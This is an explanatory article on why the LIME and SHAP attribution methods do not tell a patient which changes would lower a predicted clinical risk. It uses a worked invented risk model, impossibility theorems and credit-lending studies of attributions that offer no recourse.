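# Why LIME and SHAP do not tell a patient what to change, and what clinicians and patients need from explanations of clinical prediction models

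## What do LIME and SHAP say about one patient's predicted risk?

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining the output of a statistical or machine-learning model. In medicine, researchers often apply them to clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has, or will have, a given health outcome. Both methods take the model's prediction for one patient and give each input, such as age, smoking status or blood pressure, a number for its share in that prediction. Computer scientists call the inputs features, and this process feature attribution. The numbers are usually shown in a bar chart next to the predicted risk.

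What the bars measure depends on how the model produces its prediction and how each method divides that prediction. This determines whether a reader is right to take the longest bar for the thing most worth changing.

### How past patients become a predicted risk

Cardiologists use the SCORE-2 model to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of prognosis, the prediction of a future outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is already present.

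Developers build such a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose a mathematical form, such as a weighted sum or a collection of decision trees, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to what happened to those patients. Then they test the model on patients whose records weren't used to fit it. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe the rest of the work, which includes deciding who will use the model and for what, choosing data, dealing with missing values, comparing forms of model and measuring performance. They also warn that published studies often have severe methodological limitations. LIME and SHAP produce the same kind of chart whether the model is good or bad.

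Fitting a prediction model doesn't require knowing what causes the disease. Carriero and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately from any pattern in the data, causal or not.

A predicted risk also describes a group. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains that a ten-year risk of 11% means 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors as the patient will develop the disease. The model cannot identify which 11. An attribution divides up that group figure, so it contains no more information about the individual patient than the figure does.

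LIME and SHAP exist for models that are too large to understand by reading them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) modelled the risk of death among 14,407 people in a US health survey from 79 features. Its most accurate model added together 6,765 small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits. A clinician could inspect every tree and still not know why one patient's risk came out high.

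### What the patient may be asking

Suppose a clinician tells a patient that their predicted risk is 25%. The patient may ask why the prediction is so high, what would lower it, or what would improve their health. These questions are easy to confuse in conversation, but only the first two are about the model. Explaining why the prediction is high means identifying which inputs raised it, and relative to which patients. Finding what would lower it means changing inputs in the patient's record, such as replacing "smoker" with "non-smoker", and seeing how the prediction changes. What would improve the patient's health depends on their body, and the answer would be the same if the model did not exist.

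LIME and SHAP are used to explain why a patient's predicted risk is high. Carriero and colleagues accept that explanation methods can also show which input values would yield a lower estimate. But they object that patients and clinicians usually need causal information, which an explanation of a model based on correlations is not guaranteed to provide.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Take an invented model with three yes-or-no features that gives the risk in percentage points:

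risk = 2 + 10 (if over 65) + 4 (if a smoker) + 3 (if blood pressure is high) + 6 (if a smoker with high blood pressure)

The model has eight possible inputs.

| Over 65 | Smoker | High blood pressure | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 6 |
| no | no | yes | 5 |
| no | yes | yes | 15 |
| yes | no | no | 12 |
| yes | yes | no | 16 |
| yes | no | yes | 15 |
| yes | yes | yes | 25 |

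The patient has all three features and a risk of 25, while the person in the top row has none of them and a risk of 2. Of the 23-point difference, the model adds 10 points for age, 4 for smoking and 3 for high blood pressure. It adds the remaining 6 only when smoking and high blood pressure occur together, which statisticians call an interaction. The model doesn't determine how to divide those 6 points between the two features, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing them, and LIME and SHAP use different rules.

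### LIME: imitate the model near one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to submit inputs to the model and collect its predictions, without access to its internal workings. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

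LIME is based on the idea that a simple weighted sum can approximate a model well for cases similar to one patient, even though the model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole. The procedure has four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, changing some features and keeping others.
2. Run every copy through the model and note the prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight, large if it resembles the patient and small if it does not.
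4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the patient, $f$ the prediction model and $g$ a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the patient. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features that the explanation may contain. The imitation error is a weighted sum of squares over the altered copies $z$, with $z'$ for the same copy written as a string of ones (kept) and zeros (changed):

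$$L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the patient, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. A large $\sigma$ gives all copies almost equal weight, while a small one gives weight only to near-duplicates of the patient.

In the invented model, the altered copies can only be rows of the table. If all eight rows count equally, the best-fitting line gives age 10 points, smoking 7 and blood pressure 6. The 7 is an average, because smokers have 10 points more risk than otherwise identical non-smokers in the half of the table with high blood pressure, and 4 points more in the half with normal blood pressure.

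The patient's nearest neighbours each differ from the patient in one feature, and their risks are 15 (not over 65), 15 (non-smoker) and 16 (normal blood pressure). When the neighbourhood shrinks until only these neighbours and the patient's own row keep any real weight, the line's coefficients become 10 for age, close to 10 for smoking and close to 9 for blood pressure, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. If every changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor $w$, the coefficient of smoking is $4+6/(1+w)$, which rises from 7 at $w=1$ towards 10 as $w$ approaches 0.

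Whether LIME gives smoking 7 points or 10 depends on the neighbourhood width that someone chose. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the method, reports that the standard software sets the width to the square root of 0.75 times the number of features. For three features the width is 1.5, so each changed feature multiplies the weight by about 0.8, and smoking gets 7.3 points. The default neighbourhood is therefore wide, and the explanation is not very local.

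Convergence to 10 also assumes a plain least-squares fit. The software adds a small penalty on large coefficients. This penalty has little effect at ordinary widths, but at very small widths it dominates the fit and pulls every coefficient towards zero.

LIME's numbers need not add up to the prediction either. When all eight rows are weighted equally, the fitted line has a starting value of 0.5 and reaches 23.5 for the patient, while the model predicts 25. The 1.5-point difference is a part of the interaction that no straight line can reproduce.

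### Why two runs of LIME can disagree

Eight rows are easy to list, but thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so LIME draws a random sample (5,000 copies by default). Each run draws a new sample, which can change the result. In the invented model, LIME would give smoking a value nearer 10 if a small sample happened to contain mostly people with high blood pressure, and nearer 4 if it contained mostly people with normal blood pressure.

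Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. Later researchers mostly disagree. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists stability as one of five types of known problems, along with locality, fidelity, interpretability and computing time. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports running LIME 20 times for each example to get a consistent explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of anaesthesia research, suggests that this instability may partly explain why SHAP is more common in that field.

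A larger sample solves part of the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. They also showed that the coefficients are proportional to the true ones when the model is linear, and that a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of about zero.

Drawing more samples does not stop a LIME explanation from depending on the settings. The standard software divides each continuous feature, such as blood pressure, into four ranges that hold equal numbers of people. Two patients who fall into the same ranges on every feature get the same explanation apart from noise, while two very similar patients on either side of a boundary can get different ones. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, on a simple linear model and an example near the middle of the data, switching from four ranges to five moved all the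 coefficients close to zero. In another, the sign of a coefficient changed with the neighbourhood width. The same feature can therefore appear to raise a patient's risk at one setting and lower it at another, and a reader cannot tell this from the chart.

The software also draws each feature's value independently of the rest. Weight and waist size are correlated in real people but not in LIME's altered copies, so the explanation rests partly on the model's predictions for combinations of values that few real people have. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that choosing a sensible width gets harder as the number of features grows.

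### SHAP: average over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each player adds to every possible smaller team. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, treats the features as the players. The winnings are the gap between the patient's prediction and a baseline, the prediction for a reference person or the average prediction for a reference population. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

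$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,\bigl(|F|-|S|-1\bigr)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is each subset of $F$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to the patient's. The fraction is the weight given to that change, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

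To apply the formula, we start from the person with a risk of 2, switch the features one at a time to the patient's values, and record how much the prediction changes at each switch. Three features can be switched in six orders. Age adds 10 in all of them. In the three orders where smoking comes before blood pressure, smoking adds 4 and blood pressure then adds 9 (its own 3 plus 6 from the interaction). In the other three, blood pressure adds 3 and smoking then adds 10. The averages are 10 for age, 7 for smoking and 6 for blood pressure, so the interaction is split equally between smoking and blood pressure.

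The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For smoking, the subsets are none, age alone, blood pressure alone, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in the prediction are 4, 4, 10 and 10, so the weighted sum is 7. This is an average over comparisons, some with people quite unlike the patient, and it need not equal the fall in the prediction if this patient stopped smoking.

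SHAP values obey a rule that LIME's lack. They sum to the patient's prediction minus the baseline prediction:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i,\qquad 25=2+10+7+6$$

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They add two requirements: a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies all three. This theorem shows only that there is one way to divide the prediction once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, though people often cite it as if it made SHAP the one correct explanation.

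LIME and SHAP are closely related. Both produce a weighted sum of features, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if a particular weighting replaces the usual closeness weights. This version is called Kernel SHAP. In the invented example, the equal-weight LIME already matches SHAP, but only because no term in the model involves more than two features. If the model also added a bonus for having all three features, SHAP would give each feature a third of the bonus, while the equal-weight LIME would give each a quarter.

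Most implementations of SHAP also work from samples, because the number of subsets doubles with every extra feature. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which calculates the exact values quickly, without sampling noise.

Direct comparisons have generally found SHAP more stable than LIME when each is run repeatedly on the same case. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from several datasets and counted how many of the top-ranked features kept a clearly separate place in the ranking. For a tree-based model on diabetes data, SHAP did better than LIME in every case. On heart disease data, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 36%. Ties are counted in both figures.

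In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a method ranks highly drive the prediction. They paired three neural networks with three hospital tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. LIME did worse than a list of randomly chosen features in three of the nine pairings, while SHAP did so in none. LIME's result partly reflects its setting of only 200 samples, a small fraction of the software's default. More samples would have taken longer, however, and even with 200, they estimated that explaining 137,778 predictions would take 64 hours of computing for LIME, compared with 300 for SHAP.

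### The baseline is half of the explanation

A prediction model that uses blood pressure cannot run without a value for it, so when SHAP treats blood pressure as "absent", it takes a value from the baseline. If the baseline is a reference population, the patient's SHAP value is the average of the SHAP values calculated against each member separately. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) loosely describes the result as the average effect of setting a feature to the patient's value, and raises the question "average with respect to which distribution?"

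The table compares the invented patient, whose risk stays at 25 throughout, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Age | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, non-smoker, normal blood pressure | 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Over 65, non-smoker, normal blood pressure | 12 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Over 65, smoker, normal blood pressure | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Over 65, normal blood pressure, half of them smokers | 14 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

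All four rows are correct. Age contributes the most in the top row and nothing in the others. Smoking contributes more than blood pressure when the patient is compared with non-smokers, but less when half of the reference group smokes. The smoking value is zero in the third row because the patient does not differ from the reference person in smoking, so it does not show that smoking is harmless or that the model ignores it.

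The choice of reference group also changes explanations of real data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a model's fifteen-year mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, age and sex contributed most. When he was compared with other older men, the contribution of sex disappeared, that of age shrank, and physical activity became much more important, because older men are less active than the general population and an active 74-year-old stands out more among them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee note that epidemiologists would be unlikely to compare such a man with everybody, and they recommend reference groups that share features that can't be modified, such as age and sex. This seems the better default for patients, since it keeps age from dominating the chart.

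*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a natural zero point, and that switching the baseline between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. Many implementations also draw the reference population as a random sample of the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different samples can then produce different explanations for the same patient and the same model. TreeSHAP removes random noise from the calculation, but its explanations can still vary if the reference sample changes between runs.

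The baseline also depends on how absent features are filled in. Lundberg and Lee's definition draws their values from people who resemble the patient on the features already present. To make the calculation manageable, they also allow treating the features as independent. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* found that the two methods can give very different SHAP values when features are strongly correlated, as most clinical measurements are.

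### Reading the chart

SHAP values for one patient usually appear as a waterfall plot. The plot begins at the baseline prediction, each feature moves the running total up or down, and the last bar ends at the patient's prediction. The invented patient's plot contains the following.

| Step | Change | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline person | | 2 |
| Over 65 | +10 | 12 |
| Smoker | +7 | 19 |
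| High blood pressure | +6 | 25 |

The software normally sorts the bars by size, so their order does not show a sequence of events in the body or a list of priorities. A bar that points down marks a feature that lowers the patient's predicted risk. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with contributions in both directions. The average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%; age contributes +2, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1. The −1 describes how the model uses the medication entry and does not estimate the drug's effect.

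A plain bar chart shows the same contributions as bars starting from a common zero line. It omits the starting point and the final prediction, so the reader loses the best clue to the baseline. LIME's output is also a bar chart, typically with a range in each label, such as "systolic pressure above 150", but its bars need not add up to any particular total.

The units of a chart are worth checking first, because many models work internally in log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the chart may keep that scale. For the invented patient, the bars would then read 1.23 for age, 0.85 for smoking and 0.71 for blood pressure, and someone expecting percentage points would think all three trivial. The order of the features is the same on both scales here, but Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the most important feature,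 and even the sign of a contribution, can differ between the probability and the log-odds of the same model.

Percentages can mislead when readers can't tell whether they are absolute or relative. Padmanabhan and colleagues show a heart disease patient whose SHAP values sum to −0.19 and describe the predicted risk as about 36% lower than average. Both figures are right, because the predicted risk is 19 percentage points below an average of roughly 53%, which is a relative drop of about 36%.

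The waterfall, like most charts, gives one number per feature, so it cannot show the interaction. Nobody could tell from +7 for smoking and +6 for high blood pressure that 6 of those 13 points depend on the two occurring together. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues offer an extension, SHAP interaction values, that lists such terms separately. For the invented patient, it would list 10 for age, 4 for smoking, 3 for blood pressure and 6 for the pair, which matches the terms in the model.

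### What attributions are good for

Attributions describe how a model uses its inputs, so they are most useful for examining the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a known case in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis because of an accident in how the data were assembled. Accuracy figures would hide this fault, since the number does predict well in that dataset, but an attribution chart with "patient ID" near the top would expose it.

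They also tested whether explanations help people catch a bad model. They deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small and its subjects had technical training. The flaw was also one that anybody can recognise when an explanation highlights it, while a suspicious pattern in laboratory values is harder to spot.

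Real medical models have had faults of this type. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-ray images instead of on the lungs. They also describe a risk model that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, because the asthma patients in the training data had received especially aggressive care.

Hospitals can also use attributions to find errors in data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues did this by dividing a model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. Using 147,000 hospital records, they trained a model on the first year of data to estimate how long surgical procedures would take, then simulated its use over the next three years. Partway through the simulation, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a chart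 of one room's contribution to that error clearly showed when it began. The same kind of chart also revealed two problems the researchers had not introduced. A temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records had corrupted the entries on general anaesthesia. And a feature recording atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had gradually gone from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure for it took.

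A clinician can compare the model's reasoning with their own. In the invented chart, the 25% rests only on age, smoking and blood pressure. A clinician who knows that the patient also has failing kidneys, or that the one high blood pressure reading came after a run up the stairs, has a specific reason to distrust the figure and a fair idea of whether it is too high or too low. Experiments are needed to show how reliably clinicians read the charts this way. Even when the clinician disagrees with the chart, the model may still predict well. Carriero and colleagues show that a model can do so while some of its features point the opposite way from their true effect on the disease.

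## Does a large attribution mean that changing the feature would change the prediction?

A large attribution does not necessarily mean that changing the feature would change the prediction. Changing the feature's entry in the patient's record and running the model again tests this directly. Here are the results for the invented patient, whose predicted risk is 25%, next to the SHAP values calculated against a younger non-smoker with normal blood pressure.

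| Feature | SHAP value | Prediction after changing only this entry (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Smoker | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| High blood pressure | 6 | 16 | 9 |

Age has the largest SHAP value, but the patient cannot change their age. Smoking has a SHAP value of 7, but changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" lowers the prediction by 10. The SHAP value is smaller because it partly reflects smoking's weaker effect at normal blood pressure, which this patient does not have. A drop in the model's prediction does not mean that the patient's health would improve.

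The SHAP values add up to 23 points and the drops to 29. The 6-point difference is the interaction between smoking and high blood pressure. Changing either feature removes the whole interaction, so both drops include all of it, whereas SHAP splits it between the two features.

The choice of baseline can increase the difference between a feature's attribution and the effect of changing it. Smoking's SHAP value is 0 when the baseline person also smokes, but the drop in the prediction is still 10, because that drop depends only on the patient's record and the new entry.

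LIME's coefficients come close to these drops only when its neighbourhood is very narrow. LIME then does little more than change one entry at a time, which anyone who can run the model can do without it.

### Why SHAP values cannot put changes in order

Suppose the patient plans to stop smoking and lower their blood pressure. If they stop smoking first, the prediction falls by 10 points, from 25 to 15, and reaching normal blood pressure then lowers it by another 3, to 12. If they treat their blood pressure first, the prediction falls by 9 points, and stopping smoking then lowers it by another 4, also to 12.

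SHAP averages over such orders, so its values do not show which change should come first, and 7 is not the effect of stopping smoking in either order.

In this model, changing the feature with the larger SHAP value also lowers the prediction more, but a small change to the model reverses that. Suppose smoking adds 5 points, and high blood pressure adds 1 point plus another 6 in people over 65. Against the same young, healthy baseline, smoking gets a SHAP value of 5 and blood pressure gets 4. But this patient is over 65, so normal blood pressure would lower the prediction by 7, while stopping smoking, despite its larger SHAP value, would lower it by only 5.

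### A large bar may not affect the decision

Clinicians often compare a predicted risk with a cut-off, for example to decide whether to offer a drug. The changes needed to get below the cut-off depend on where it is set, which the SHAP chart does not take into account. Changing either smoking or blood pressure would bring the invented patient's predicted risk below a cut-off of 20%, but changing both would not bring it below 10%, because the prediction cannot fall below 12% while the patient is over 65.

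*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this argument with the example of a rejected loan application in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The weights do not show whether the applicant needs to change one of them or both, or whether changing both would still not be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not regard this as a defect of attribution methods, which were designed to explain predictions, not decisions.

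*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) gives an example from insurance pricing. For one building, the model predicted a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 0.40, compared with an average of 0.32. The SHAP values of the four features the owner could change summed to about −0.002, which suggests that the owner could do almost nothing to lower the prediction. A direct search found four sets of changes that would lower it to between 0.17 and 0.34. SHAP did identify the right feature, since basement type had the value largest in magnitude (−0.041) and three of the four sets changed it. But because that value was negative, a reader would think the basement was already lowering the prediction and was best left alone.

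### When the chart is no better than a guess

These could be unlucky cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general for any method that satisfies two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

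SHAP satisfies both. LIME does not satisfy the first, so the theorem does not cover it.

Because of completeness, two models can give a feature the same attribution even when changing that feature would move their predictions in opposite directions. Suppose a model uses only systolic blood pressure. The baseline person has a pressure of 120 and a predicted risk of 10%, and the patient has a pressure of 150 and a predicted risk of 20%. Completeness requires the attribution to be +10 percentage points, whatever the model predicts for other pressures. In model A, the risk rises at a constant rate from 120 to 150. In model B, it rises by 0.75 points per unit to 25% at a pressure of 140, then falls by 0.5 points per unit. If the patient's pressure drops from 150 to 145, the prediction falls to about 18% in model A and rises to 22.5% in model B. Linearity extends the argument to models with many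 features.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attributions for one case and has to choose between two claims about the model, for instance that raising a feature would raise the prediction or that it would lower it. The user's specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and their sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the claim. The theorem is

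$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin to choose between the two claims gives a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 50%. Always accepting the first claim gives a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% in both cases, and no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous, and at least part of the baseline population must lie outside the range of values in question. According to the paper, a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to bend as model B does, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The invented three-feature model does not meet the first assumption because its features are all yes-or-no. Its mismatches come from averaging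 and from the baseline.

Linear models are an exception. If feature $j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$, its SHAP value is

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the baseline average. A reader who knows how far the patient is from that average can work back to the coefficient and predict the effect of any change. This matters in medicine because logistic regression, a common form of clinical prediction model, is linear on the log-odds scale unless its developers add interactions or curves. Even then, the bar alone can mislead. A patient with exactly average blood pressure gets a value of 0, although lowering the pressure would still lower the prediction.

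Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, in response to the objection that the theorem concerns the worst case and nobody designs clinical models to defeat SHAP. For a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three were collections of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test cases. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output,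 and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did better than guessing on the images.

The test of direction is somewhat unfair to SHAP. It treats a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, but in a linear model the attribution's sign also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the baseline. A careful reader would check this and do better on simple models. The theorem covers such readers too, so the general result still holds. LIME scored better, but the researchers drew its altered copies close to each case, so its scores may not carry over to the standard software, which uses a much wider neighbourhood.

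Their practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. They give a formula for how many queries this takes. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit. With $n$ randomly chosen values, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

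$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and the paper's example with ten features needs roughly 20,000. The number of queries would rarely be an obstacle for a clinical model with a handful of changeable features.

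### Similar patients, opposite directions

A better attribution method would not fully solve the problem. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous for every model, though both properties are desirable. Recourse sensitivity means that the attribution always points in a direction that would get the person the outcome they want, if such a direction exists within their reach. Continuity means that a tiny change in a person's data never makes the explanation jump.

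Model B shows why the two conflict. Its predicted risk peaks at a pressure of 140 and falls on both sides. Suppose patients can move their pressure by up to 20 units and want the prediction to fall by at least 5 points. For patients below 136, only lowering the pressure works. For those above 148, only raising it works. No clinician would recommend that, but the example is only about the model's output. Between 136 and 148, either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative below 136, meaning "lower it", and positive above 148, meaning "raise it". If it changes smoothly, it must pass through zero somewhere between 136 and 148. A patient at that point gets no direction from the attribution, even though either one would work.

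Fokkema and colleagues prove this for any number of features. Their theorem applies to every attribution method, including LIME, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues' result holds for any patient, whereas under Fokkema and colleagues' theorem an attribution can still be right for most patients and fail only near places where the best direction switches.

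This conflict doesn't arise for linear models either, at least when the aim is to cross a fixed cut-off. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, because an explanation meant to help people change a prediction must above all do that. They also suggest listing every direction that works instead of choosing one. The patient at the turning point would then get a list with both directions, and neighbouring patients would get similar lists.

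Explanations can also change for the same patient when developers retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, such as weight and waist size. Two equally good models may rely on different features in such a pair. A ranking that is faithful to each model can then reverse up to half the time when only the random seed used in training changes, so a patient told that weight matters more than waist size may be seeing an effect of the seed. Averaging the attributions over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the correlated features tied.

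### Reasons without recourse

The best figures on how often real lists of important features fail to help the people who receive them come from lending. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose those reasons with SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons would help applicants get approved. They call lists of features that an applicant could not use to change the outcome "reasons without recourse".

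They trained models on three public credit datasets, with 5,842, 1,000 and 120,268 people. For each applicant a model rejected, they listed the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, since the US consumer finance regulator recommends listing four. Then they tried every change to each feature except plainly impossible ones, such as getting younger. A feature counted as responsive if changing it alone could lead to approval.

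The table gives percentages of rejected applicants. "Boosted trees" are models that add together many small decision trees.

| Dataset and model | One change could be enough | LIME lists a responsive feature | SHAP lists a responsive feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
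| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

Cheon and colleagues stress that 77.3% of SHAP lists for the logistic regression on HELOC, a home-loan dataset, contained no responsive feature. But that figure includes the 59% of applicants who had no responsive feature to list, because no single change would have been enough. It is fairer to count only the 41% who could have succeeded with one change. SHAP listed a responsive feature for a little over half of them, and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the German data, SHAP listed a responsive feature for almost no one.

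Logistic regression did no better than boosted trees overall, even though neither theorem applies to linear models. The lists failed because some features could not change and others could not move the prediction far enough to reach the cut-off. One applicant's SHAP list consisted of past late payments, age, number of dependants and credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use). The applicant could not change the first three, and no change to the fourth would have led to approval. The list omitted two features that would have worked, monthly income and having multiple credit lines.

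Removing the unchangeable features from the list helps, as the last column shows. It helps a lot on the German data, where only 9 of 36 features can change, but more than half of the applicants who could have succeeded with one change still get no useful reason.

On the HELOC dataset, 22.2% of the applicants rejected by the logistic regression and 53.1% of those rejected by the boosted trees would have been rejected whatever they changed, but LIME and SHAP still produced four reasons for each of these rejections.

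These percentages do not apply to clinical models, which have different features and often no single cut-off, but the cause of the failures does. Age and sex contribute heavily to many medical predictions, so a list of the largest contributions will often begin with features that the patient cannot change.

### Scoring features by whether they reach a target

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one feature that would bring the prediction to the target:

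$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{target}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

$A_j(x)$ is the set of changes that person $x$ could make through feature $j$, including automatic effects on other features. (Another year of account history, for example, also adds a year of age.) The paper's example is a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. The number of loans can fall to two, one or zero, and the model would approve the applicant at two and at zero but not at one, so this feature scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

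For the invented patient, smoking and blood pressure each allow only one change, so every score is 0 or 1.

| Target risk | Smoking | Blood pressure | Both changed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 1 | 1 | reaches it |
| 15% or less | 1 | 0 | reaches it |
| 12% or less | 0 | 0 | reaches it |
| 10% or less | 0 | 0 | does not reach it |

With a target of 15% or less, the scores point to smoking, which the SHAP chart places below age. The last two rows contain only zeros, because scoring one feature at a time cannot distinguish a patient who can succeed by making two changes from one who cannot succeed at all. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling people when they need a combination of changes, and alerting the developers when no change would work.

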